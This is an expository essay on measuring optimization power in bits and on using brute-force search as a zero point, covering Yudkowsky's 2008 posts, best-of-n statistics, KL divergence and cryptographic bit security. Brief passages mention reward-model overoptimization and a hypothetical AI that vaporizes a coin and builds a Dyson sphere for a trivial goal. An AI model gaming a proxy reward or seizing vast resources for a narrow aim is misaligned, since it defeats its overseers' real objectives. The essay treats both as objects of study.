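# Brute-force search as the zero point for measures of intelligence

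## Counting optimization in bits, and the problem of effort

People who study intelligent agents often use "optimization" broadly, to mean producing outcomes that rank high in some order of preference and that chance would rarely produce. Engineers designing cars, chess programs and natural selection all optimize in this sense. They have so little else in common that a measure covering all of them has to be based on results. The best-known measure is the probability, expressed in bits, that a random choice would have turned out at least as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in a series of blog posts in 2008.

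The count of bits leaves out effort. A searcher with no skill can get a good result by trying enough candidates, so some later measures set zero at the result such a searcher would reach with the same effort. Brute-force search then scores zero, however long it runs. People have disputed this choice of zero point since the comments under Yudkowsky's first post.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

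*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle. Someone who tried one random arrangement per Planck interval (about 10^-43 seconds) would need many times the age of the universe to get even a wagon. Randomly rearranging only the parts of the air conditioner would usually leave it not working. So a driver would rank vastly more arrangements below the Corolla than at its level or above. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but building it still required finding one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good.

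Turning this into a number takes two ingredients. A preference ordering is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, which may contain ties and which carries no statement of how much better one outcome is than another. A reference measure is a probability distribution over the outcomes that stands for "no optimization". If the outcomes are finite in number, the simplest reference measure gives each the same weight, and measuring comes down to counting. Now take the outcome that the process actually achieved, add up the weight of every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and call the total p. Then

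optimization power = log2(1/p) bits.

If only one random choice in a million would match or beat a result, then p = 1/1,000,000 and the result scores log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of random choices that would do as well.

A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), works through a smaller case. A puzzle has eight equally likely states. Six tie for worst, a seventh is better, and the eighth is best. A solver that reaches the best state scores log2(8/1), or 3 bits. If it stops at the second-best state, two of the eight are at least as good, so it scores log2(8/2), or 2 bits. Any of the bottom six scores 0 bits, since all eight states are at least as good. A solver that also perfectly solves a second, separate puzzle of this kind scores 6 bits in total, because bits from independent systems add. The reader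 found this odd for a measure of power, since the solver is no better than before. The bits measure what a process did on a particular occasion, and measuring its ability requires an average over occasions.

The measure uses only an agent's ranking of outcomes, not its utilities, which are the numbers decision theory uses to represent how much an agent values each outcome. Yudkowsky explained why in a third post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so we can't tell from average utilities of 40 and 80 which of two agents is better at getting what it wants. The share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved has no such arbitrary scale, so we can use it to compare agents with different goals.

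However, the number of bits does not measure how valuable a solution is. In *How to Measure Optimisation Power* (2012), a forum thread that the researcher Stuart Armstrong started, one participant imagined a problem in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach a value of at least 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

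The problem also limits the score. Another comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit. Because the formula doesn't count the resources used, the score stays the same even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is really gone.

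### What exhaustive search scores

The basic unit of search effort is the evaluation, or query, which is one check of how good a candidate is, such as test-driving a prototype or running a draft program against its tests. Blind search ignores any structure in the problem. It either draws candidates at random or goes through a list of all of them (exhaustive search, or brute force). A blind searcher learns from each evaluation how good that candidate is, but not where to look next.

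A reader named Toby put two tasks to Yudkowsky. The first is to write ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ, which leaves only all zeros or all ones. The second is to write ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 pass the first test, so success there scores 9,999,999 bits. The second task scores less because it has far more solutions, even though it is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the pattern at once, but that it would be the harder of the two for someone trying random strings against a tester whose workings are hidden. Optimization power therefore measures how hard a problem is for blind search, whatever method solved it.

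Blind search can itself be scored as a method. Suppose a safe has 2^40 possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and only one opens it. A locksmith who can feel the mechanism might need a hundred tries, while a machine that dials every combination in order needs about 550 billion on average. Both score 40 bits because both open the safe. Exhaustive search finds the best outcome on any finite problem, so no method can outscore it. Tim Tyler made this objection in the comments under *Optimization*, writing that if the measure takes no account of evaluations, time or resources, then "the 'best' algorithm is usually an exhaustive search". He wanted to use the ordinary measures again, such as the number of trials, the number that have to run one after another, and the cost of reaching a solution. These can be measured without knowing what the unexplored part of the space contains.

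Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this consequence. A program had recently solved checkers, playing provably correct moves from the opening position. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, evidently his own, describes that program as "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)" in its domain. On this view, exhaustive search deserves full marks because it drives the outcome as far as it can go. But the qualification about efficiency is a concession that power is only part of what people want to know about a searcher.

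Shane Legg, who worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, raised a different objection, though the two are easily confused. Legg wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the space has no structure or a deceptive one. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of finding the shortest vector. Adding dimensions makes the space arbitrarily large and increases the number of bits, but the task gets no harder. Yudkowsky answered that people should distinguish the difficulty of a problem (how much mental effort it seems to demand) from the optimization power that goes into the result and the intelligence behind it. That distinction is fair, but correcting for effort can fix only Tyler's case, not Legg's. The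 simple program that walks down Goetz's slope uses very few evaluations, so correcting for the number of evaluations only makes it look better.

When Tyler repeated the objection in Armstrong's thread, another participant replied that the measure already accounts for effort, because it is based on the outcome achieved. If someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and the AI spends that year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish, it achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler pointed out that exhaustive search would then score differently over ten minutes than over ten years. The participant agreed, but said this was not a defect as long as the score applies to a whole system (agent, code, hardware and power supply) rather than to an algorithm in the abstract. Tyler accepted that the objection was largely ineffective against this version of the measure.

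He may have given up too much. Comparing two algorithms requires running them on the same hardware for the same time, which makes effort an explicit term again. The figure of zero is also too low. A blind search that stops early still has the best candidate it has found. After n evaluations, that candidate is typically worth about log2 n bits, or one more bit for each doubling of n, and this is the brute-force baseline.

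### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's own remedy was already in the first post. He recalled a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. That reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code belong in the accounts as lines spent, where managers book them as lines produced. Memory and processing power are likewise costs. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to measure a system's optimization power and then divide it by the resources used:

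intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

Yudkowsky's shorthand for this was "efficient optimization", which the follow-up post widened to efficient *cross-domain* optimization because skill in one narrow field was not enough. Dividing by resources explains how he could call evolution stupid while admitting that no engineer can yet build a butterfly: natural selection spends billions of years and a planet full of organisms on its designs. It also answers a reader who objected in the comments that, on this definition, a man who loses his limbs becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful. He described intelligence as the efficient use of time, computation, memory, senses and limbs, so someone who can shape the world as he wishes without limbs must be very intelligent.

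Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at Yudkowsky's institute, reused the formula from the blog in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They compared two agents with equal ability to shape the world, one of which needs much more computing time and other resources. The agent that needs less seems to be optimizing more intelligently, so they described intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used.

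Applied to the safe, the division does what Tyler asked. If evaluations are the resource, the locksmith gets 0.4 bits per try and the dialling machine gets less than a ten-billionth of a bit. But Yudkowsky doubted the division within weeks. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed him on how economists measure productivity, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he called the division "very naive" and admitted that it was handwaving, a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Blind search supports his point, since an 80-bit target takes about a trillion times as many random tries as a 40-bit one, whereas the division gives both minds the same score when the second uses only twice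 the resources.

Dividing by time instead does not fix the measure. In *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion thread on the follow-up post, one reader asked whether optimization should be measured as a rate, in bits per second. The reply was that this rate rises in proportion to clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

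Yudkowsky thought he might have to give up on a single number and settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. In the same post he remarked that no search space is easy or hard in any absolute sense, unless the standard is simple random selection, which he took as his base case. This is close to a brute-force zero point, but his measure uses the odds for a single random draw, whereas a brute-force baseline gives the random searcher as many draws as its rival had evaluations.

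Suppose a searcher reaches a 40-bit result after 1,024 evaluations, a budget with which blind search would typically have reached about 10 bits. One option is to credit the searcher with all 40 bits, because the outcome is just as improbable and consequential however many evaluations it took. Another is to subtract the 10 bits and give a score of 30, on the grounds that anyone could have reached the first 10 by running the same number of evaluations. A third is to report the 40 bits and the 1,024 evaluations side by side, without combining them into a single score, and to rank two searchers only when one does at least as well as the other on both measures.

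## Why blind search gains one bit per doubling of effort

The 10 bits that blind search reaches with 1,024 evaluations follow from elementary probability. Everyone in the dispute accepts this result, and they disagree only about how to use it. The derivation also shows how exact the zero point is and which kinds of search it fits.

### Waiting for a hit

Suppose a share p of all outcomes would count as a success, and a searcher draws outcomes at random, each draw independent of the rest. Let E be the average number of draws up to and including the first success. The searcher always spends one draw. With probability 1 − p that draw misses, and the searcher is back where it started, with E more draws to go on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives

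E = 1/p.

A random draw hits a k-bit target with probability 1/2^k, so blind search takes 2^k draws on average. Each extra bit halves that probability and doubles the expected number of draws. Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) argues that randomness has no power of its own. In its examples, chance takes 4,096 tries to reach 12 bits and about 10^30 to reach 100 bits. Yudkowsky admitted that this exponential relationship is true by definition.

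The number of draws needed for a first success varies widely around its average of 1/p. The chance of at least one success in 1/p draws is only about 63%. A 50% chance takes about 0.69/p draws, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p, a little over two doublings beyond the average.

The only property of the problem that this calculation uses is p. A commenter in *How to Measure Optimisation Power* described two tasks that can have the same p. One is to find the number y that makes x + y equal z, and the other is to find true-or-false values that give a logical formula the required result. A blind searcher needs the same number of tries on both, even though subtraction solves the first at once and nobody knew a fast general method for the second.

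The effort soon becomes very large. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied this doubling to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Finding someone in the top 1/32 of writers takes 5 bits. Finding someone at that level in four unrelated skills takes 20 bits, so an employer has to test about a million people to find one. Even testing everyone in the world, roughly ten billion people, would yield only about 34 bits. The effort of training people grows much more slowly, because each extra skill adds to the training time, whereas in selection it multiplies the number of people to test.

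A combination lock shows where the multiplication comes from. *Worse Than Random* describes one with 20 numbers and four steps, which has 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 combinations. If the lock clicked at each correct number, a thief could find the four numbers one at a time in at most 80 tries. An ordinary lock gives no such hint, so each try tests a whole combination, and a failure rules out only that combination.

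### The best of n draws

Often there is no pass mark, so the searcher draws as many candidates as its budget of n evaluations allows and keeps the best one. This is called best-of-n. To score the result, we give each candidate a rank share, which is the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as it. If the ranking has no ties and is fine enough, the rank share of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so on average one draw in ten lands in the top tenth. The best candidate is the one with the smallest rank share.

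If we add one fresh draw to the n, each of the n + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best. The new draw therefore beats the old winner with probability 1/(n + 1), which is also the winner's average rank share. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) state the complementary result in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, that best-of-n beats a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, where "at most" allows for ties.

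The average score in bits takes one more step, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Measure the score first in natural units, as ln(1/rank share). The chance that a random draw scores more than s is then e^−s. Light bulbs that never age, with an average life of 1, have lifetimes that follow the same rule. So n draws behave like n such bulbs switched on together, and the best draw corresponds to the last bulb still burning. With n bulbs lit, the first failure comes after 1/n on average. The remaining n − 1 are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The total is the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits:

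average score of best-of-n = H_n / ln 2, or about log2 n + 0.83 bits.

| Evaluations n | log2 n | Average score of the best candidate (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 20.76 | 0.83 |

Going from one draw to two adds 0.72 bits, and going from two to four adds 0.84. After a few dozen draws, each doubling adds at least 0.99 bits, but always less than one.

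In the first row, a single random draw averages 1.44 bits even though it involves no search. Half of all draws land in the top half and score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, an eighth score at least 3, and so on. Counting only whole bits gives an average of 1, and the fractional parts add the other 0.44. Subtracting log2 n therefore puts blind search near zero, but not exactly at it. Subtracting H_n / ln 2 instead makes the average exactly zero, and subtracting about log2 n + 0.53 puts the median run at zero.

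These corrections are small compared with the random variation between runs. For large n, the score of best-of-n has a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, so beating log2 n by 2 bits in a single run is very weak evidence that a searcher is better than blind search. A larger margin is stronger evidence, because the chance that blind search beats log2 n by m bits or more is at most 1/2^m, which is less than one in a thousand for 10 bits.

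Small spaces and ties lower all of these figures. In the eight-state puzzle of the previous section, where six states tie for worst, a single random draw averages 0.63 bits. The best of eight draws averages about 2.5 bits, whereas the formula gives 3.9, which exceeds the puzzle's maximum of 3. Search gains one bit per doubling only while n is small compared with the number of draws needed to hit the best outcome, because more draws can't improve the result once that outcome has been found.

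### Sampling against listing

Random guessing takes longer on average than working through a list because it can repeat combinations that have already failed. On the lock with 160,000 combinations, random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, and working through a list takes 80,000.5. The list is also certain to open the lock within 160,000 tries, whereas random guessing has a 37% chance of failing in that many.

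With K targets among N candidates in shuffled order, the targets divide the N − K failures into K + 1 stretches of equal average length. The searcher gets through one stretch and then hits a target, so the average number of trials is

(N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1),

against N/K for random sampling with repeats. The ratio between the two is always less than 2, so listing saves less than one bit of effort, and it comes close to that only when there is a single target. With a hundred targets the saving is about 1%. For most purposes the two kinds of blind search can share one baseline.

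The small saving depends on knowing that the lock's combination stays the same. Yudkowsky noted that if the combination changed every second, even trying 0-0-0-0 repeatedly would do as well as random guessing. On an ordinary lock that strategy is hopeless, and its score relative to blind search gets worse with every try.

The order of the list also matters when targets cluster. Some dials accept a number up to two marks away from the right one, so neighbouring combinations tend to succeed or fail together. Random guessing then usually takes fewer tries than going through the list in order, and moving the dial in steps of five takes fewer still. But choosing steps of five uses a fact about how the lock works, so the search is no longer blind. Shuffling the list restores the formula without using any such fact.

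### Splitting the work over machines

In a blind search no result affects where anyone looks next, so a thousand machines can take a thousandth of the list each and never communicate. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (2026), works through an example from code-breaking. A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values. At 5 nanoseconds per trial, one processor would need nearly 3,000 years to try them all. With 65,536 processors, each trying its own 2^48 keys, the job takes a little over 16 days. The total is still 2^64 trials. (On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm gains two bits per doubling instead of one, but it doesn't divide this cleanly.)

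Running a blind search on ten times as many machines for a tenth of the time therefore gains the same number of bits, so the baseline depends only on the total number of evaluations. A search in which each step depends on the last, such as breeding plants over many generations, can't freely replace time with more machines.

Counting evaluations could understate the cost of a search if the machines needed expensive connections. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* (Wiener, 2003) accounts for this by defining a method's full cost as all its hardware (processors, memory and wiring) multiplied by the time it is in use. The full cost of exhaustive key search grows in proportion to the number of keys, apart from a small factor for the length of each key, because its processors need almost no shared memory. For some cleverer methods, counting steps alone overstates the advantage over blind search.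 Shanks' method for the discrete logarithm problem, on which several encryption schemes rely, takes about n^(1/2) processor steps for a problem of size n, but it needs so much memory that its full cost is about n^(2/3).

The count also relies on every evaluation taking about the same effort, which is nearly true of keys. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, guidance from the US standards institute for designers of new encryption schemes, estimates that finding a key for AES, a widely used cipher, takes about 2^143 elementary operations if the key has 128 bits, 2^207 if it has 192 and 2^272 if it has 256. That is 2^15 or 2^16 operations per key tried, so the total doubles almost exactly with each added bit. The effort varies more for car prototypes, because an inspector can reject a heap of loose parts at a glance, while a car that runs needs a test drive. Effort then has to be counted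 in hours or money, and the bits gained per doubling will depend on how that effort is distributed across the candidates.

### How far best-of-n shifts a distribution

People who work on language models routinely use best-of-n, in which they draw n answers from a model, rate each one with a reward function, and keep the highest-rated. The reference measure here is the model's ordinary output, which already solves many tasks that random text never would. To measure how much the selection changes the probability of each possible answer, they usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new procedure produces. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

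For best-of-n the change in the odds has a simple form, which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives for continuous rewards. Selection multiplies the probability of each outcome by n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of ordinary draws that score no higher. With n = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely and a median answer half as likely. To get the divergence, average the logarithm of that factor, which is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. The winner's F lies below t only if all n draws do, which has probability t^n, and from this the average of ln F comes out as −1/n. Hence

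divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in natural units, or nats, of about 1.44 bits each. In bits this is 0 for a single draw, 8.6 for 1,024 draws and 18.5 for a million. Again each doubling adds slightly less than one bit. The values are lower than the average scores in the table, and a lone random draw gets exactly zero.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats this divergence as the amount of optimization done. In its example, someone keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen subset, and the divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. When the subset is every outcome above some rank, this equals Yudkowsky's measure of the optimization power needed to reach that rank.

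For several years papers quoted ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n gives the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so that answer's probability can at most double and the divergence never exceeds one bit. At n = 1,024 the formula gives 8.6 bits. The formula is nearly right when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, or about 0.002 nats for a thousand draws and a δ of one in a billion.

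Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, no two share a reward, and the rewards are spread continuously, without gaps. The proof uses the same mathematics as the light bulbs, since ln n − (n − 1)/n is the divergence between the lifetime of the last of n bulbs and that of a single bulb. Translating lifetimes into real answers may merge distinct cases, which can only reduce the divergence. The formula is therefore nearly exact for blind search through an enormous space with few ties, but not for a model that gives the same answer half the time.

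### Unreliable checks, and bits against value

Both formulas depend on the evaluator ranking candidates correctly. Suppose one candidate in a million is genuine, a 20-bit target, and the check wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand. The search will then stop after about a thousand draws with a candidate that appears to meet the 20-bit target, but about 999 times in 1,000 that candidate will be bad. More draws don't help, because bad candidates pass the check about a thousand times as often as genuine ones turn up.

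When the evaluator is a learned approximation, more selection can do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting where a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judges. They used its labels to train a second, proxy model, then optimized against the proxy, and found that pushing the proxy score too far can lower the gold score. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) typically got to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to go that far. In such cases, the bits gained measure improvement in the proxy's ranking.

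Even with a perfect evaluator, extra bits may add very little value, as in the earlier problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. When values follow a normal curve, the best of n draws is typically somewhat less than √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. If men's heights were exactly normal with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the tallest of 1,024 men would be about 23 centimetres above the average, and the tallest of a million about 34. The second search takes nearly a thousand times the effort to gain ten more bits, which add about 11 centimetres.

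Mroueh proved a general limit of this kind. If high values under the reference distribution are at least as rare as on a normal curve, a procedure with a divergence of D nats can't raise the average value by more than √(2D) standard deviations. For best-of-n with 1,024 draws, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations and the actual gain is about 3.2. The limit applies to every method of optimizing and can be exceeded only if the reference distribution has fatter tails.

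How much value each bit of search adds depends on how quickly higher values become rare. If the chance of exceeding a value falls exponentially, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the best result. If the distribution has a fatter tail, where that chance falls as the inverse square of the value, as it roughly does for some kinds of wealth, then 1,024 times as many draws typically make the best result 32 times as large.

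## The case for scoring only the bits beyond brute force

Researchers judged intelligence against brute force decades before anyone proposed counting optimization in bits. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon started from the fact that people and computers can take only a limited number of steps. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers B options, there are B^D plans of D steps, so ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion plans. Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert this "exponential explosion of search".

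Newell and Simon concluded that although problem solving always involves search, the amount of search doesn't measure how much intelligence a solver shows. They admitted that this sounds paradoxical. They argued that a task is a problem because it would take a lot of search to solve without intelligence, and that a solver who knows enough goes almost straight to the answer. Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could substitute one number after another for X, which Newell and Simon would not call intelligent. Or it could subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C. If X is a whole number between one and a million, substitution takes about half a million tests on average, while the algebra takes three steps.

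Newell and Simon also described a case in which intelligence makes no difference. If the solutions are scattered so randomly among the candidates that no information could help anyone do better than random search, one searcher may be luckier than another but not more intelligent. Intelligence matters only if the space has a pattern that the searcher can detect and use to decide where to look. Dembski and Marks similarly argue in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) that, on average, no algorithm beats random search without repeats unless it uses information specific to the problem. This is the main reason for setting zero at brute-force performance, which is what a searcher achieves without such information.

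### Excess bits

To get a number, we compare the search that a solver did with the search that a blind searcher would have needed for an equally good result. Blind search needs 1/p evaluations on average, so a solver that used n evaluations was faster by a factor of (1/p)/n. The logarithm of that factor is the log speed-up:

log speed-up = log2((1/p)/n) = log2(1/p) − log2 n = excess bits.

Excess bits are the optimization power that remains after subtracting the brute-force baseline, so the two names stand for the same quantity.

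Suppose three searchers each hit a 40-bit target. The first needs 2^40 evaluations (about a trillion), the second 2^30 (about a billion) and the third 2^10 (about a thousand). All three have 40 bits of optimization power, but their excess bits are 0, 10 and 30. The second searcher did about a thousandth of the work of blind search, and the third about a billionth. Anyone with a list of the candidates and enough computing power to check a trillion of them could have matched the first, so we can infer nothing about its method from its success, only that it could run that many evaluations.

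Yampolskiy's *Efficiency Theory* (2011) proposed improvement over the brute-force algorithm as the common factor in a unified theory of information, complexity, communication and computation. Chis-Ciure and Levin, Dembski and Marks, and Achille and Soatto have each published a specific measure that assigns zero to blind search.

### How the score behaves

Subtracting the brute-force baseline gives blind search a score of about zero at every budget, apart from the small corrections and random variation described in the previous section. Tyler's exhaustive search in *How to Measure Optimisation Power* makes about 526,000 times as many evaluations in ten years as in ten minutes. In a large enough space, the longer run therefore gains about 19 bits of optimization power, all of which the subtraction removes.

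A searcher that does worse than chance gets a negative score. For example, a program that keeps making small changes to a design and accepts only improvements might have a 15-bit result after 2^10 evaluations, 5 bits better than blind search would typically have. It then gets stuck because every small change makes the design worse. If it has found nothing better after 2^20 evaluations, its score is −5. Each doubling of the evaluations without improvement lowers the score by one bit. If each check of the coin counts as an evaluation, the score of the AI with the Dyson sphere falls from 1 bit to about −19 after a million checks.

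Excess bits from independent facts add. Suppose a codebreaker learns one fact that leaves only one in 2^10 of the possible keys, and a second, unrelated fact that leaves only one in 2^5 of those. The two factors multiply, so the excess is 10 + 5 = 15 bits. But the scores of separate stages don't always add up to the score for the whole. On the lock that clicks at each correct number, a thief finds each of the four numbers by blind search and so scores zero at each stage. For the lock as a whole, the combinations amount to 17.3 bits and the thief needs at most 80 tries, or 6.3 bits, which leaves 11 excess bits. These come from the clicks, which let the thief search for each number separately, so that the tries at the four stages add instead of multiplying.

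If effort is measured in evaluations, a faster clock makes no difference, because the same search uses the same number of evaluations on any machine. Other units also work, as long as both searchers are measured in the same one. If each evaluation takes a thousand arithmetic operations, counting operations instead of evaluations multiplies both efforts by a thousand and leaves the speed-up unchanged.

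Excess bits can also be read as evidence of skill. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the original score as how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer. Someone who doubts that a searcher has any skill would naturally compare it with a blind searcher on the same budget, whose chance of doing as well is at most n × p, or 1/2^(excess bits). Blind search with a billion evaluations would match the second searcher's 40-bit result about once in a thousand runs, whereas a single random guess would match it about once in a trillion tries. When someone runs n tests and reports only the best one, statisticians make the same correction by multiplying its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) by n.

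A commenter on the post objected that the score shares a weakness of p-values. If any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance would rarely produce it. Subtracting the baseline doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of what blind search would do.

Another comment there describes a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He gets in on the first try and earns the maximum number of excess bits, while Einstein, without the password, could only guess. The score measures how much search the knowledge saved, regardless of who acquired it. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a discussion thread on another of Yudkowsky's posts, summarizes that post as offering two possible divisors: the resources a system needs or the amount of prior optimization that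 went into it. The second would count the work behind the password, but that work is much harder to measure than the number of tries.

### Subtracting the baseline or dividing by effort

Several other ways of combining bits with effort give the three searchers the same order. The last column assumes a million evaluations per second.

| Evaluations n | Excess bits | Bits divided by n | Bits divided by log2 n | Bits per second |
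|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 0 | 3.6 × 10^−11 | 1 | 0.000036 |
| 2^30 | 10 | 3.7 × 10^−8 | 1.33 | 0.037 |
| 2^10 | 30 | 0.039 | 4 | 39,000 |

A plain ratio of bits to evaluations gives very short searches high scores. A blind searcher that stops after four draws has about 2 bits, or half a bit per evaluation, which is nearly thirteen times the third searcher's rate.

Bits per second also depend on the hardware. Suppose Richard Kennaway's desk calculator, from *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, tries a thousand candidates per second for the 40-bit target. It would take about 35 years, at 0.00000004 bits per second. A version a billion times faster would finish in just over a second, at 36 bits per second, but both would score zero excess bits.

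Dividing by log2 n is a more serious alternative. It gives the number of bits gained per doubling of effort, so blind search scores one, and it shows how a method scales. Suppose a planner can discard all but 3 of the 30 options at every step. For a plan of D steps, it has to check 3^D plans, while blind search has to check 30^D. The planner therefore gains 3.1 bits per doubling however long the plan is, but its excess bits grow by 3.3 with every step and reach 33 after ten. The constant ratio is arguably the better way to describe a method across problems of all sizes.

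The ratio is less suited to measuring the work saved on a single job. A searcher that finds a 400-bit target in 2^390 evaluations has done about a thousandth of the work of blind search, like the second searcher above, but its ratio is only 1.03. The ratio also changes with the unit of effort. If each evaluation takes 1,024 operations and we count operations, blind search scores 0.8 on a 40-bit target and 0.89 on an 80-bit one, so it no longer has a fixed score. If a searcher succeeds on the first try, log2 n is zero and the ratio is undefined.

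Subtraction also gives the answer Yudkowsky wanted for his two minds in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* If each arithmetic operation counts as one evaluation, the mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations scores about 0, no better than blind search, and the mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion scores about 39. If an evaluation takes many operations, both scores are higher, but the gap is still 39 bits.

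Hanson had suggested describing a system by its production function, which gives its output as a function of its inputs. The brute-force baseline is the production function of a searcher with no skill, and it sets an exchange rate of one bit per doubling of effort. Economists usually compare unlike goods by their market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that this lets hedge funds decide what things are worth. The exchange rate from blind search needs no market. It also agrees with the partial ordering he fell back on, since a searcher that gets more bits from the same effort always has more excess bits. It can also rank the pairs that the partial ordering does not.

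Yudkowsky estimated that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. With that many experiments, blind search reaches about 146 bits, enough to find one particular sequence of 73 DNA letters. Living things are far less likely to arise by chance than that sequence, so natural selection still has a large positive score. But engineers who matched one of its designs after a million experiments would score about 126 bits higher.

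Yudkowsky's post suggests a reason not to use a slightly cleverer searcher than brute force, such as one that always moves uphill, as the zero point. On a smooth slope, natural selection progresses slowly by trying small variations, while a person might work out the gradient and curvature and jump ahead. Neither is a better standard for how easy the slope really is. Choosing any baseline with some skill means deciding which patterns are too obvious to deserve credit. Blind search avoids that decision, although someone still has to choose the space it searches.

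### Cryptographers already do this

An attacker can always try all 2^k values of a k-bit key, so designers aim for a cipher on which no attack does better. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds an attack that beats this exhaustive search, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack that found a 128-bit key in 2^100 trials would be a serious break, even though the 65,536 processors of the earlier code-breaking example would need about three billion years to run it.

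The usual rating depends on both an attack's running time T and its success probability ε, because some attacks succeed only occasionally. The attack gets log2(T/ε) bits, and the security of the cipher is the lowest rating of any attack. Lee (2024) explains the division by ε in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*. An attack that works one time in a thousand has to be run about a thousand times before success becomes likely, so the total running time is about T/ε.

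If we count time in key trials, every blind attack on a k-bit key gets the same rating of k bits. Trying all the keys takes 2^k trials and always works, while a single guess takes one trial and works with probability 1/2^k. An attacker who tries 2^20 of 2^128 keys and then gives up succeeds with probability 1/2^108, so the rating is still 128 bits.

An attack's excess bits are the key length minus the attack's rating. In time T, blind search finds a k-bit key with probability T/2^k, and the attack finds it with probability ε. Dividing the attack's probability by blind search's and taking the base-2 logarithm gives k − log2(T/ε), which is the key length minus the rating. If the three searchers were attacks on a cipher with a 40-bit key, their ratings would be 40, 30 and 10 bits, and their excess bits would be 0, 10 and 30, as before. The formula also covers unreliable searchers. One that makes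 2^10 evaluations per run on the 40-bit target and finds it in only one run out of 1,024 has 20 excess bits, instead of the 30 it would have if it always succeeded.

The rating works less well when the attacker only has to answer yes or no. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random, and the attacker tries to distinguish its output from true randomness. A coin toss is right half the time, so cryptographers usually define ε as the margin above one half. For any generator with a 128-bit seed, some simple test achieves a margin of roughly 1/2^64 with almost no computation. The formula then gives little more than 64 bits of security, although finding the seed by brute force takes 2^128 trials.

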